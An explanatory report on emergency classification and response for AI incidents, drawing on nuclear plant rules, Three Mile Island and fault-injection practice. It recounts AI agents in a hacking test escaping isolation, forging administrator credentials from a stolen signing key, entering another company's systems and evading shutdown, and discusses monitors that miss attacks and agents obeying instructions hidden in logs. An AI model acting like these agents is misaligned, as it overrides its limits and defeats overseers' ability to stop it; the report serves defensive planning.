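| 17 July: OpenAI asks Hugging Face about its own data | As on 16 July | Unchanged |
| 19 July: an alert at 12:03, with the first stops at 17:37 | Isolation lost. Agents also obtain secrets that open the monitoring tool and other systems | Company emergency at least, general emergency once staff know about the secrets |
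| 20 July: the stolen credentials match | Isolation and perimeter lost, monitoring compromised | General emergency |
| 21 July: OpenAI accepts responsibility | As on 20 July, with one version of the model still to be found | General emergency |

An alert in May would have helped most. It would have brought the observation from the team that made it to somebody with the authority to stop the test, about seven weeks before OpenAI stopped it. In June, the on-call staff could also have compared their own ambiguous evidence with an emergency that had already been declared.

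The June row is the least certain, because staff might have called the alert a normal part of a hacking test. Similarly, nuclear operators do not have to declare an emergency when a planned activity produces an expected reading, as long as the work goes to plan and the plant stays within its licence. An AI company would need both conditions. Agents attacking their assigned targets would be expected, but any contact with the internet would call for a declaration, even if it resembled the assigned exercise.

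The rule might not have prevented the restart. Plant staff may lower the emergency class when the condition that caused it has ended and they have met any other site requirements. OpenAI's responders had closed the route they knew about, and might sincerely have reported that isolation was restored. To prevent the restart, the company would have needed a stricter condition for ending an emergency, such as a test in which skilled people tried to get out of the repaired environment and failed.

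The rule would not have helped from 11 to 17 July, because OpenAI had no reading to classify. On 19 July, if the alert itself showed that an agent had got out, a 15-minute limit would have required a decision by 12:18, more than five hours before the first stops.

This comparison is weak evidence for the thresholds, because anyone writing them after July knows what to look for. September offers a slightly fairer check. The agent that questioned a public chatbot had gone outside its limits, and the automatic stop then failed. Two barriers had therefore failed, and under the rule that is a company emergency. OpenAI's pause afterwards went at least that far. The nuclear industry is more lenient about failed stops. Its final guide no longer calls for an emergency if an automatic shutdown fails but staff promptly shut down the reactor another way. That exemption would not have covered the September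 run, which staff took hours to stop.

### Triggers that wait for harm

Many rules for AI incidents begin only when somebody has been hurt. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a set of eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, then tried it on ten incidents. The criteria are:

1. whether AI was a cause
2. whether the incident falls within scope
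3. whether it is serious enough to escalate at once
4. whether it belongs to a pattern of related incidents
5. what harm it has done, and how severe that is
6. whether containing it needs international cooperation
7. whether irreversible harm in one country affects others
8. whether it was a near miss that exposes a wider weakness

Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer all meet the third criterion without proof of harm. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They think such triggers are justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences.

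Five of the ten incidents were classified as needing escalation, two as alerts and three as needing no international response. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude. They were harder to apply to harm that accumulates. For example, users of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, each of which might score only two or three on a five-point severity scale. Gomez and colleagues escalated this case by assessing the images together. But neither it nor a case about psychological harm from chatbots reached level four in any single category of harm, so the result seems to have depended on the researchers' judgement of the total.

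The same team designed the criteria and applied them, so the trial is weak evidence of how well other people would use them. The first criterion could also delay classification in a live emergency, even though it allows for degrees of confidence. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders knew that somebody had taken over the package service. If they had first needed to establish that an AI agent was responsible, they might have had to investigate before classifying the incident. Gomez and colleagues did leave intent out of their criteria, partly because responders can rarely determine it at that stage.

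They argue that two laws wait too long. Their reading of the EU's AI Act matches its text. A "serious incident" under Article 3(49) must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

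They incorrectly quote California's SB 53 as covering the theft of weights that results in "death, bodily injury, or property damage". The definition in the Business and Professions Code, as signed in September 2025, covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury. It applies the same condition to loss of control. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

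SB 53 has one trigger that requires no injury, as Gomez and colleagues recognise. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue at length over whether the July break-in met those conditions, since the test was designed to produce hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further than either law on this point, committing companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including the theft of weights, within five days.

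These definitions determine what a company must report, usually days later. If a company also used them to decide when to declare an emergency, it could see an agent enter another firm's computers and not declare one because nobody had been injured.

### Weakened claims and warning signs

A company could also treat anything that undermines its reasons for believing a system is safe as an incident. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model, giving a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

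For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without security training to find and exploit a weakness in realistic software. If a customer without that training used the model to do so, the developer would report the event even if the customer had done no damage. The definition needs no list of failure paths, because even an unexpected event counts if it contradicts a claim.

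One weakness is that the company writes the claims. A vague case would be hard to contradict and would produce few reports, so someone independent would need to check that the claims were specific enough. Ortega also limits the proposal to released models, which would exclude the agents in July because they were still in testing. He notes that it could in principle cover internal use. With that extension, the May observation would have been reportable if OpenAI had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet. The safety case it described in September relied on that assumption.

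A company can use Ortega's rule to decide when to notify and barrier counts to decide how strongly to respond. The two work well together because a safety case is a natural place to list the barriers and the evidence that each one works.

Another approach is to watch for warning signs in the behaviour of AI systems generally. The Institute for Security and Technology lists seven:

- scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend
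- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

It ranks the overall situation from level 0, where there are no signs, to level 5, where control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment or measurable harm.

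This scale suits a government deciding how worried to be over the next year, but it would serve an on-call engineer poorly. Specialists may dispute for months whether a model is scheming, because that depends on its goals, whereas an engineer can check in minutes whether an agent has reached the internet. The Institute also reports that all seven signs have already appeared in experiments, research or real use, so a company that declared an emergency whenever it saw one of them would always be in an emergency.

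### The cost of a false alarm

Declaring early makes sense even when the emergency is probably not real, if a false alarm is cheap enough. Let *p* be the chance that the emergency is real, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *B* the loss that declaring now would avoid. A declaration costs *C* with probability 1 − *p* and saves *B* with probability *p*. It is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

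*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Suppose a needless stop costs $100,000 in lost research (*C*) and a timely stop would avoid $4.9 million in damage (*B*). The threshold is then 1/50, or 2%. If staff stop work at exactly that threshold, an average of 49 out of 50 stops will be needless, and the company will still break even.

*B* is only the part of the loss that a declaration now would prevent. If the agents have already copied everything they wanted, stopping them prevents little further loss, so the threshold rises. *C* can also include harm to other people, such as those hurt in a needless evacuation or patients at a hospital that loses an AI service.

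Each class should therefore need a different amount of evidence. With *B* still at 49, an alert that costs 1 is worthwhile above a probability of 2%, a company emergency that costs 10 above about 17%, and a general emergency that costs 100 above about 67%. In practice *B* would usually rise with the class, because more barriers have failed and more damage is possible. The figures still show why the lowest class should have a low cost. An alert that only requires a manager to look at the evidence and pause one test can often be wrong without doing much harm.

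The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5% chance of the worst loss of control should make decision-makers treat it as a security priority. Under the cost rule, a 5% threshold is right when the avoidable loss is 19 times the cost of a false alarm. The ratio could be far higher for a catastrophe, but drastic action to prevent one could also make a false alarm far more costly.

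The formula is of little use to a tired engineer, who can't tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance. With barrier counts, responders don't have to make that estimate, because the people who set the thresholds made it before the emergency. Nuclear planners could draw on risk studies of individual plants, which found, for instance, that a long loss of all alternating-current power contributed heavily to the risk of core damage at many plants. Losing it for more than 15 minutes while the reactor is hot therefore became a Site Area Emergency. AI companies have no comparable evidence, so their first thresholds will rest largely on opinion. To improve those thresholds, they would have to record every alert, including the false ones.

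False alarms also make people stop believing later alarms, which the simple formula leaves out. If staff respond half as effectively after a run of false alarms, *B* falls from 49 to 24.5 and the threshold rises from 2% to about 4%. A company that declares emergencies too readily can therefore make its later declarations less useful.

The nuclear industry has dealt with this partly by removing triggers. The final guide no longer requires an emergency declaration for minor coolant leaks, or for a tornado that strikes the site without causing further trouble. The Nuclear Energy Institute concluded that staff could handle these events under ordinary procedures. The institute also added a second condition to some thresholds. A high radiation reading in the containment is no longer enough to conclude that the coolant system has failed, because the instrument may be picking up radiation from inside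 intact pipes. Staff must also see a sign that water is escaping.

An AI company could likewise require a second sign from an independent source, such as the cloud provider's records as well as its own. This would reduce false alarms, but an agent could prevent a declaration by disabling one of the sources. The "cannot be determined" rule should therefore override the requirement for a second sign, so that a source that stops reporting counts against the barrier.

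### Barriers that fail together, silently or not at all

The count is most informative when the barriers are independent. A reactor's barriers are separate physical structures, though one water-level reading can count against two of them. The AI barriers in the illustration might all depend on the same login system. In July, the agents were already outside their limits when they found secrets that opened OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a single intrusion threatened several safeguards at once. A company in that position could go from no declared emergency to the highest class in minutes, with no warning from the lower classes.

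Before an exercise, planners can look for shared dependencies by listing the logins, machines and people each barrier relies on and checking whether anything appears on more than one list. If one administrator's account controls both the sandbox and the stop button, theft of that account should count against both barriers. Ideally the company would separate the two controls, but the rule for declaring an emergency has to describe the system it has now.

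Safeguards that fail silently are harder to deal with. A reactor cannot tamper with its gauges, but a capable agent might alter a log or behave well while it believes someone is watching, so a clean reading is weaker evidence than it would be in a power station. Staff can test a barrier with a harmless program that tries to get out and should set off the alarm. They can also treat test results as expired after a fixed period, so that the condition of a barrier not retested by then counts as unknown. Neither measure would reliably expose an agent that recognised the test and let it succeed.

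Some serious harms leave all three barriers intact. A customer might persuade a model to help with a biological weapon through the ordinary service, while the model stayed inside its limits and the logs worked. The nuclear barriers have a similar gap because they do not cover used fuel stored in a pool outside the reactor, so the guide adds separate triggers based on radiation levels and the depth of water in the pool. An AI scheme would also need separate triggers, and the three that Gomez and colleagues escalate without waiting for harm would be a reasonable start.

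Slow harms need another kind of trigger. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A situation like this has no obvious beginning, and an emergency declared over it would never end. They suggest borrowing from banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses rise above a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate or severity of harm. Developers don't yet measure these harms in the same way, so a shared tolerance is unlikely soon.

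### Emergency powers and the temptation to misuse them

A government emergency declaration can affect much more than a company's own software. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in October 2026 that many US state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any human-made threat to life or property. A governor who declared one over AI might be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Cato points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had allowed a governor to extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

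For AI emergencies, Cato proposes an objective trigger, approval by the legislature within a short period such as 14 days, a fixed end date and a list of the powers that apply to AI. The trigger might depend on a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved, for example that an AI system had disrupted the power grid. Public anxiety or a company's unchecked internal warning would not be enough.

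A count of failed barriers is more objective than a general impression of danger, and outsiders can check it afterwards. But the judgement clause and the treatment of missing readings, the two provisions that make the nuclear rule fast, are also the easiest to abuse. A governor could claim that nobody could determine whether an AI system was under control, and for some systems that claim might always be true.

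The company and the government can apply different standards. A company stopping its own systems mostly bears the cost itself, so it can act on one engineer's judgement or a missing log. A state that wants to seize a data centre should need confirmed losses and an independent finding. The main objection is the delay this causes, though Cato argues that the limits it proposes would still let a governor act in the first hours of a real crisis. The delay would matter most if the company refused to stop, and legislators could allow for that case with a narrow power to order a temporary shutdown.

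Companies are more likely to be tempted to declare too little than too much. Declaring an emergency brings in regulators, journalists and lawyers, so a manager may prefer to call the same facts a technical fault. If nuclear operators discover that an earlier event met the threshold for an emergency and nobody declared it, they must report it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour, though they do not declare an emergency that is already over. An equivalent rule for AI would have required Anthropic to tell a regulator about its three past intrusions on the day it found them, 24 July 2026.

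## Acting before the cause is found

Once staff declare an emergency, they have to start protecting people and systems, even if nobody knows what has gone wrong. Operators at a US nuclear power station faced this problem in 1979, misread the state of the reactor and turned a small fault into a partial meltdown. The industry then rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators could act before they had identified the fault. AI companies can borrow this approach, although an AI agent, unlike a reactor, might look for ways around the response.

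### How Three Mile Island changed nuclear procedures

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. As pressure rose in the cooling system, a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the power used to open the valve was off, so the operators assumed that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

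The operators at Three Mile Island had no instrument that showed whether water covered the reactor core. They judged by the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. Because that level was high, they cut back the emergency cooling water to keep the pressuriser from filling completely, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The core overheated and part of it melted.

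The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not treat their mistake as the fundamental cause. Their training had paid too little attention to serious accidents, and they could easily have read the written procedures as telling them to do what they did. Regulators and manufacturers had concentrated on sudden breaks in huge pipes and neglected combinations of small faults. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor had warned that operators in a similar event had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none before the accident.

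Under the procedures of the time, operators had to identify the accident and then follow the instructions written for it. If they identified it wrongly, they could follow those instructions perfectly and still damage the reactor. A *function-based procedure*, which engineers also call symptom-based, tells operators how to restore a vital function from the symptoms they observe, without a diagnosis. At plants of the common Westinghouse design, operators check six functions in order of priority:

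1. stopping the nuclear reaction
2. cooling the core
3. removing heat through the steam generators
4. protecting the reactor vessel from cracking
5. protecting the containment
6. keeping the right amount of water in the cooling system

Nuclear reactor operators deal with the most serious problem first. If the core is overheating, they increase the supply of cooling water whether the leak is from a broken pipe or a stuck valve.

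The change took years. According to the NRC's *Task HF4*, the agency told every plant in December 1982 to submit a programme for rewriting its emergency procedures, and began auditing the results in 1984. In 1986 it warned that many operators did not seem to be developing or using the new procedures properly. The NRC (2005) still asked plants that write their own guidelines to include steps that work without a diagnosis.

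The NRC's analysts assumed that better procedures of every kind would cut human error by 30%. *Task I.C* estimates that this would lower the frequency of core melt in pressurised-water reactors from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 years of operation, and credits about three quarters of the gain to the emergency procedures. These figures are forecasts based on the assumed 30% and do not measure what the new procedures achieved.

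Function-based procedures also have a weakness. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a report by the consultancy Wood-Leaver and Associates, raises the concern that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, which could leave operators with an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. The consultants recommended working through the possible accident sequences to check that the instructions would work in each one. AI planners can do this on a small scale by testing every first action against both causes they prepared for a scenario.

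Operators can still act on a cause they recognise. *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, describes two sets of procedures at Point Lepreau, a Canadian plant. One is for accidents whose cause operators recognise and that have a specific procedure. The other is for upsets in general, which operators recognise from the plant's critical safety measurements. An AI company could likewise keep a specific plan for a stolen password, and a general plan for when the cause is unclear or the specific plan isn't working.

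### Six actions that need no diagnosis

For an AI company, the vital functions are roughly the three barriers: keeping a system inside its limits, being able to see and stop it, and protecting the outer perimeter. Staff can begin to restore them with six actions. The table shows one way a company might divide the authority to order these actions. An alert would be enough for the three least disruptive, and a higher emergency class would trigger the others.

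| Action | Who may order it | How staff undo it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Any on-call engineer | Delete the copies once investigators have finished | Storage, and private data to protect |
| Limit what the system can reach | Any on-call engineer | Reopen one connection at a time | Tasks that need those connections fail |
| Revoke credentials | On-call security staff | Issue new credentials and never restore the old ones | Other services that share a credential break |
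| Pause related systems | Duty manager | Resume each system after a separate check | Delayed research, interrupted customers |
| Stop computation | Duty manager for one kind of run, an executive or deputy for a whole model | Restart from saved work, with approval from someone outside the team | Lost work, a long outage |
| Warn outsiders | Duty manager if another organisation is in danger, an executive for a public statement | Issue a correction, since nobody can withdraw a warning | Legal exposure, alarm over a possible mistake |

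Staff should not follow this order rigidly. If an agent is already inside another company's computers, staff should phone that company at once and should not put off cutting a connection just to finish copying logs.

In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that a developer secure its logs, record which version of the model was running and save all prompts and outputs in order before anyone settles on an explanation. The developer has the best access to the evidence but also strong reasons to prefer a reassuring account. Xiyue offers the proposal as an early draft for criticism, but events in July support it. The agents had stored files in an account at an outside company, and because OpenAI preserved those files, it found the Hugging Face credentials that linked the two companies' investigations. Switching off a machine erases its working memory, so engineers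 should disconnect it from the network and copy the memory before turning it off.

**Limiting reach.** On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's staff blocked the routes they knew the agents had used, and the agents found another. On 20 July, the staff at first blocked all outgoing network access from the research sandboxes. Blocking everything is easier to get right than listing suspicious routes, but it also stops legitimate work.

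**Revoking credentials.** Cancelling the credentials in use may not be enough. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found code that earlier agents had left behind and a stored signing key, the secret a service uses to mark new credentials as genuine. They used these to make themselves a new administrator credential. Responders therefore also have to replace the signing keys and look for accounts the system has created. OpenAI removed 22 such administrator accounts in the first hours of 20 July.

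**Pausing related systems.** Pausing only the model behind the Hugging Face attack would not have stopped those agents on 19 July. A pause is easier to end safely if the company states what must happen before it is lifted. Paubox's *OpenAI strengthens safety controls after model targeted Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model on 7 August because of the model's possible hacking ability. The pause was still in force on 18 August, and OpenAI said it would last until all the work had moved to a more secure environment.

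**Stopping computation.** Staff must stop the running copies and prevent new ones from starting. On 20 July OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym and removed it from its index of tests. It later locked down the model's weights. These measures were costly, and OpenAI also delayed its most advanced training runs.

**Warning outsiders.** A useful warning can leave out the cause and give the accounts and network addresses involved, the times of the activity and a person to call. Xiyue suggests telling the public whether the developer has paused access, who is reviewing the incident and when the next update will come, but giving technical details of the attack only to people who need them for the repair.

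Staff can lose time working out who may give each order. In August OpenAI promised to clarify who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems or notify others, and who approves a restart.

### Automatic cut-offs and deliberate escalation

Companies can have software take some of these steps without waiting for a person. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) divide the response into detection, escalation and containment. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

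Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers for accidents and deliberate escalation against a system that resists control. He sorts the measures for both approaches into three classes by how much infrastructure responders would have to restrict.

| Class | Circuit breakers | Deliberate escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on critical infrastructure | Automatic off switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, other AI systems used against it |
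| 1: significant limits | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, divided national networks, emergency control of computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, severed cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production |

Most of what a single company can do falls in class 0, which disrupts at most one data centre. In deliberate escalation, people at progressively higher levels must authorise each step, and they keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher says that a circuit breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected.

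Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not explain how responders would tell whether a failure is accidental. Responders can avoid choosing between the two approaches by cutting off the system automatically, as if the failure were an accident, and restoring it slowly, as if the system were an opponent. This would have suited OpenAI before its July restart. The drawback is a longer outage when the failure was an accident.

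Escalating gradually can also take too long. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped but has not yet set up copies elsewhere. Responders could use up that period on a series of mild steps. This favours a broad first cut, but a broad cut does more damage if the alarm is false. He proposes using a class of measures only when the expected harm from the incident is roughly as great as the harm the measures would do. Responders who don't know the cause will find the expected harm hard to estimate, so a company should decide on its first automatic cut beforehand.

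### Drastic measures that may fail

Several of the more drastic measures might do great harm without containing anything. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that class 1 measures work only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can control. A system that had spread to people's home computers might keep running.

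Vermeer, a RAND researcher, assessed three extreme options for stopping an out-of-control AI: an electromagnetic pulse from a weapon set off at high altitude, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI systems built to fight it. He found serious limitations and risks in each. Players in RAND's crisis games had asked for electromagnetic weapons, but Vermeer considers the effect of a high-altitude pulse highly uncertain because the shielding of real equipment varies. The pulse could also wreck critical infrastructure and lead to nuclear war.

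According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer thinks completely shutting down the global internet would be particularly difficult. Vermeer also proposes programs that would hunt the runaway system or compete with it for computing resources. Gruetzemacher objects that a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as the system it pursued, so responders might end up with two systems to control.

Shutting down electricity would probably contain more, but Gruetzemacher expects class 2 measures to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He would require extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level, and he accepts that nobody may be able to get such confidence quickly. These measures are therefore poor candidates for action before the cause is known, and governments can only discuss them in a tabletop exercise.

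Some engineers would prefer to build the cut-off into the hardware. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. If officials let it lapse, the chips would stop without anyone having to find the system using them. The think tank acknowledges that today's versions would need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that all countries with access to such chips would have to cooperate.

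### Causing small failures on purpose

Large internet companies have long practised handling failures on the systems their customers use. In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately cause a limited failure in a working system to see whether it and its staff cope. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off randomly chosen servers in its live service, during working hours so that engineers are there to respond. Amazon began holding "GameDay" exercises in the early 2000s, in which staff shut down equipment on a large scale, sometimes a whole data centre. Google has run yearly disaster tests since 2006 that also cover people and procedures, for example by treating an office as unreachable.

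Three safeguards make this tolerable:

- **A small scope.** Engineers start with one server or a small share of users. A later Netflix tool exposes one small group of users to the fault and compares it with a similar group that has normal service.
- **A stop condition.** The team decides beforehand what result will end the test. Netflix's tool stops if the affected users have noticeably more trouble starting videos, and Amazon's cloud business sells a fault-injection service that customers can connect to their own alarms.
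- **A rollback.** The team prepares a way to return to the previous state, and ideally tries it before the experiment.

The published results come mostly from the companies that ran the exercises. In one of Google's tests, staff at a data centre did not know how to get an emergency purchase of generator fuel approved, a problem that testing the generators alone would not have revealed. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited its rehearsals of moving traffic out of a whole region. The rehearsals probably helped, but Netflix had also designed its service to run in several regions, so nobody can know how it would have managed without them.

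An AI company could start by withdrawing one credential from a few internal agents, which should report the problem and wait. The company would stop the test if any agent tried to find another credential or use a forbidden route, and would restore access by issuing a new credential. Testing AI agents this way requires more caution than testing servers, because a server that loses its connection fails, whereas OpenAI's agents in July looked for ways round obstacles. The company should therefore run the test in an isolated copy before trying it on agents that do real work.

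Developers have begun related work. OpenAI is adding automatic probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and decoys designed to raise an alarm. Outsiders can also find weaknesses that a company's own staff miss. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several that were previously unknown, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. But probes and injected faults cover only failures that somebody has thought of, so they mainly show whether known safeguards work.

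### Why a shutdown needs a real test

The light at Three Mile Island showed that the valve had lost power, and the operators took this as proof that the valve had closed. An AI company can make the same mistake with a message that its stop command succeeded, because the message may confirm only that the system received the command.

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident is first-hand evidence of the problem. Staff missed one version of the model in their first shutdown, perhaps because it had little traffic. The automatic stop that did not trigger in September is less well documented, since the public details come mainly from news reports of OpenAI's account.

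A company can test its stop with a drill:

1. Engineers start a harmless job on several groups of computers. A controller adds a few little-used copies without telling the players where they are.
2. The controller asks the person on call, on an ordinary night, to stop every copy with the tools and permissions that person normally has.
3. Evaluators record when the person gives the order and when the first and last copies stop.
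4. Evaluators check the machines through a source that does not depend on the stop tool, such as network traffic or power use.
5. They check again an hour later, because scheduling software often restarts jobs that end unexpectedly.
6. A manager approves the restart, and the team records how much work the stop destroyed.

In some drills, the person on call should deliberately not answer. OpenAI is building a system that automatically ends tests if staff do not respond to an alert within a short time, and a company can only find out whether such a system works by leaving an alert unanswered.

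The cost of stopping a job in a drill depends mostly on how often the job saves its progress. Suppose a job uses 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each and saves once an hour. A stop at a random moment wastes half an hour of work on average, or about $1,000. With 100,000 chips, it wastes about $100,000, plus the time needed to restart. Companies can therefore afford frequent drills on small jobs and can schedule the occasional large one just after a save. They should repeat the drill after major changes to their systems because, as OpenAI observes, several unrelated changes can combine to create an unintended gap.

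A successful drill shows that the company can stop a program that does not resist. Engineers can make the drill harder by using a harmless program that copies itself to other machines within the test area. Even the harder drill does not test whether the company can stop an AI system that anticipates the shutdown, so a good result is not a reason to relax other safeguards.

### When responders depend on the system under suspicion

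Staff at an AI company may use its models to search logs, write repair code and summarise the emergency for managers. If one of those models is suspected of causing the emergency, it could leave out evidence or suggest a harmful repair, either deliberately or because the fault behind the emergency also distorts its analysis.

Switching to another model from the same developer offers limited protection. Several OpenAI models took part in the July activity, and some of the agents on 19 July used a model from the same family as Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents did not always distrust goals that other agents gave them. An assistant that reads a suspect agent's logs might therefore follow instructions hidden in those logs.

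Automatic monitors have the same weakness if they run on related models, and they miss things even when nothing has compromised them. Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its Claude Opus 4.6 risk report against 40 simulated attacks, running each through the monitor ten times. Half of the attacks got past it every time, and it caught only eight in all ten runs, according to Axios. Responders should not treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the danger has passed.

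Giving up AI assistance completely would also slow the response, since Hugging Face's staff believed it had saved them days in July. A company can follow Hugging Face's advice to prepare another model beforehand, and can choose one from a different developer. During an emergency, staff can give that model copies of the logs but no credentials or power to change systems, and check its important conclusions against the original records. After the July incident, OpenAI used its own models to look for weaknesses in its infrastructure, but had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate key findings.

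Exercises can reveal how much staff depend on the suspect system. Halfway through, a controller can announce that the company's AI assistant can no longer be trusted and see which tasks stop. Controllers can also give players a fluent summary, supposedly written by the assistant, that omits one alarming log entry. If nobody opens the log, the players are relying on the summary as the Three Mile Island operators relied on a misleading indicator light.

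## Who takes part and how often

An on-call team can practise halting a test run in an hour without involving anybody else. Practising the phone call to a company whose computers an agent has entered requires that company to take part too, and practising an order to suspend rented hardware may also require a cloud provider and a regulator. Exercises on that scale are expensive, so organisations have to ration them. Under *graded participation*, small exercises are frequent and larger ones, with more organisations, are rarer. US nuclear power stations and English hospitals work this way.

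### What small and large exercises find

Small exercises mostly find faults inside one organisation, such as an expired permission or an engineer who has never used the stop tool. They also take few enough working hours to repeat after each repair. Four engineers who drill for an hour every month spend 48 hours a year between them. The 50 or so experts at CISA's four-hour exercise in 2024 spent about 200 hours in total, not counting travel and planning.

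Large exercises reveal problems between organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about the break-in, and drilling only its own staff would not have shown either company how long it would take to combine the parts. The number of pairs grows quickly, from three among three organisations to 28 among eight. Planners can test most of these connections separately by phoning each contact at an awkward hour, and keep the large exercise for decisions that several organisations have to make together.

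How often people need practice also depends on their ordinary work. Skryabina and colleagues point out that healthcare staff, unlike police and firefighters, often do not routinely use their major-incident skills. On-call engineers at an AI company are somewhere in between. They diagnose faults every week, but most have probably never had to tell another company that an AI agent is inside its network.

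### The nuclear schedule

*Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires each nuclear plant to exercise its own emergency plan every two years. State and local authorities exercise the plans for the surrounding area on the same cycle with full participation, meaning that enough of their staff physically take part to show they could handle the accident in the scenario. Members of the public do not have to take part.

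Between these exercises, plant staff hold drills, at least one of which must combine several functions, such as classifying the emergency and notifying the authorities. Staff also test communications with neighbouring state and local governments every month and with federal emergency organisations every year.

Authorities with duties at several plants must take part fully in one exercise every two years. In the others, they may practise only decisions and communications, without sending out crews. Plants must also let state and local governments join their drills on request. If a government refuses to take part in emergency planning, the plant holds the exercise with those that are willing.

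Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluate how the plant's staff perform and the critique they hold afterwards, and check what the operator did about earlier weaknesses. FEMA assesses the state and local response. The NRC's own staff typically take part in only four full-scale exercises a year.

This schedule may change, because the NRC proposed in July to loosen the emergency planning rules that include it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 29 December 2026 as the planned date for the final rules.

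### Why the NRC halved the number of plant exercises

Nuclear plants originally had to exercise their own emergency plans every year. The NRC's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness* (1984) had already let state and local governments take part less often. In December 1992, the Virginia Electric and Power Company asked the agency to let plants hold their exercises less often too. The company argued that the yearly exercise took much staff time, added little to safety and only confirmed abilities that the plants already had. It said an exercise every two years would be enough for a formal check and would free staff for other preparations or their normal jobs.

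*Final Amendments to 10 CFR Part 50* (Taylor, 1996) reported the comments to the NRC's commissioners. Fifteen of the 18 letters supported holding the exercises every two years instead of every year, but 12 of those 15 came from utilities, which would have less work to do. Pennsylvania objected that the yearly exercises kept state liaison staff and their counterparts at the plants proficient, and that "a 2-year gap will lessen proficiency." The Clean Water Fund of North Carolina argued that people living near plants were entitled to the strictest protection possible, and that halving the number of exercises would weaken it.

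The agency made the change in 1996 but required drills in the years between exercises. It argued that plant staff could learn things in a drill that were hard to learn in a formal exercise. Instructors could coach them, and staff could solve the simulated problem without controllers stepping in to keep the accident going. Duke Power, another utility, thought that drills would be more realistic and would encourage staff to think about more likely accidents. The NRC had told operators in 1987 that the yearly exercise did not have to end in severe core damage, but many kept writing exercises that did.

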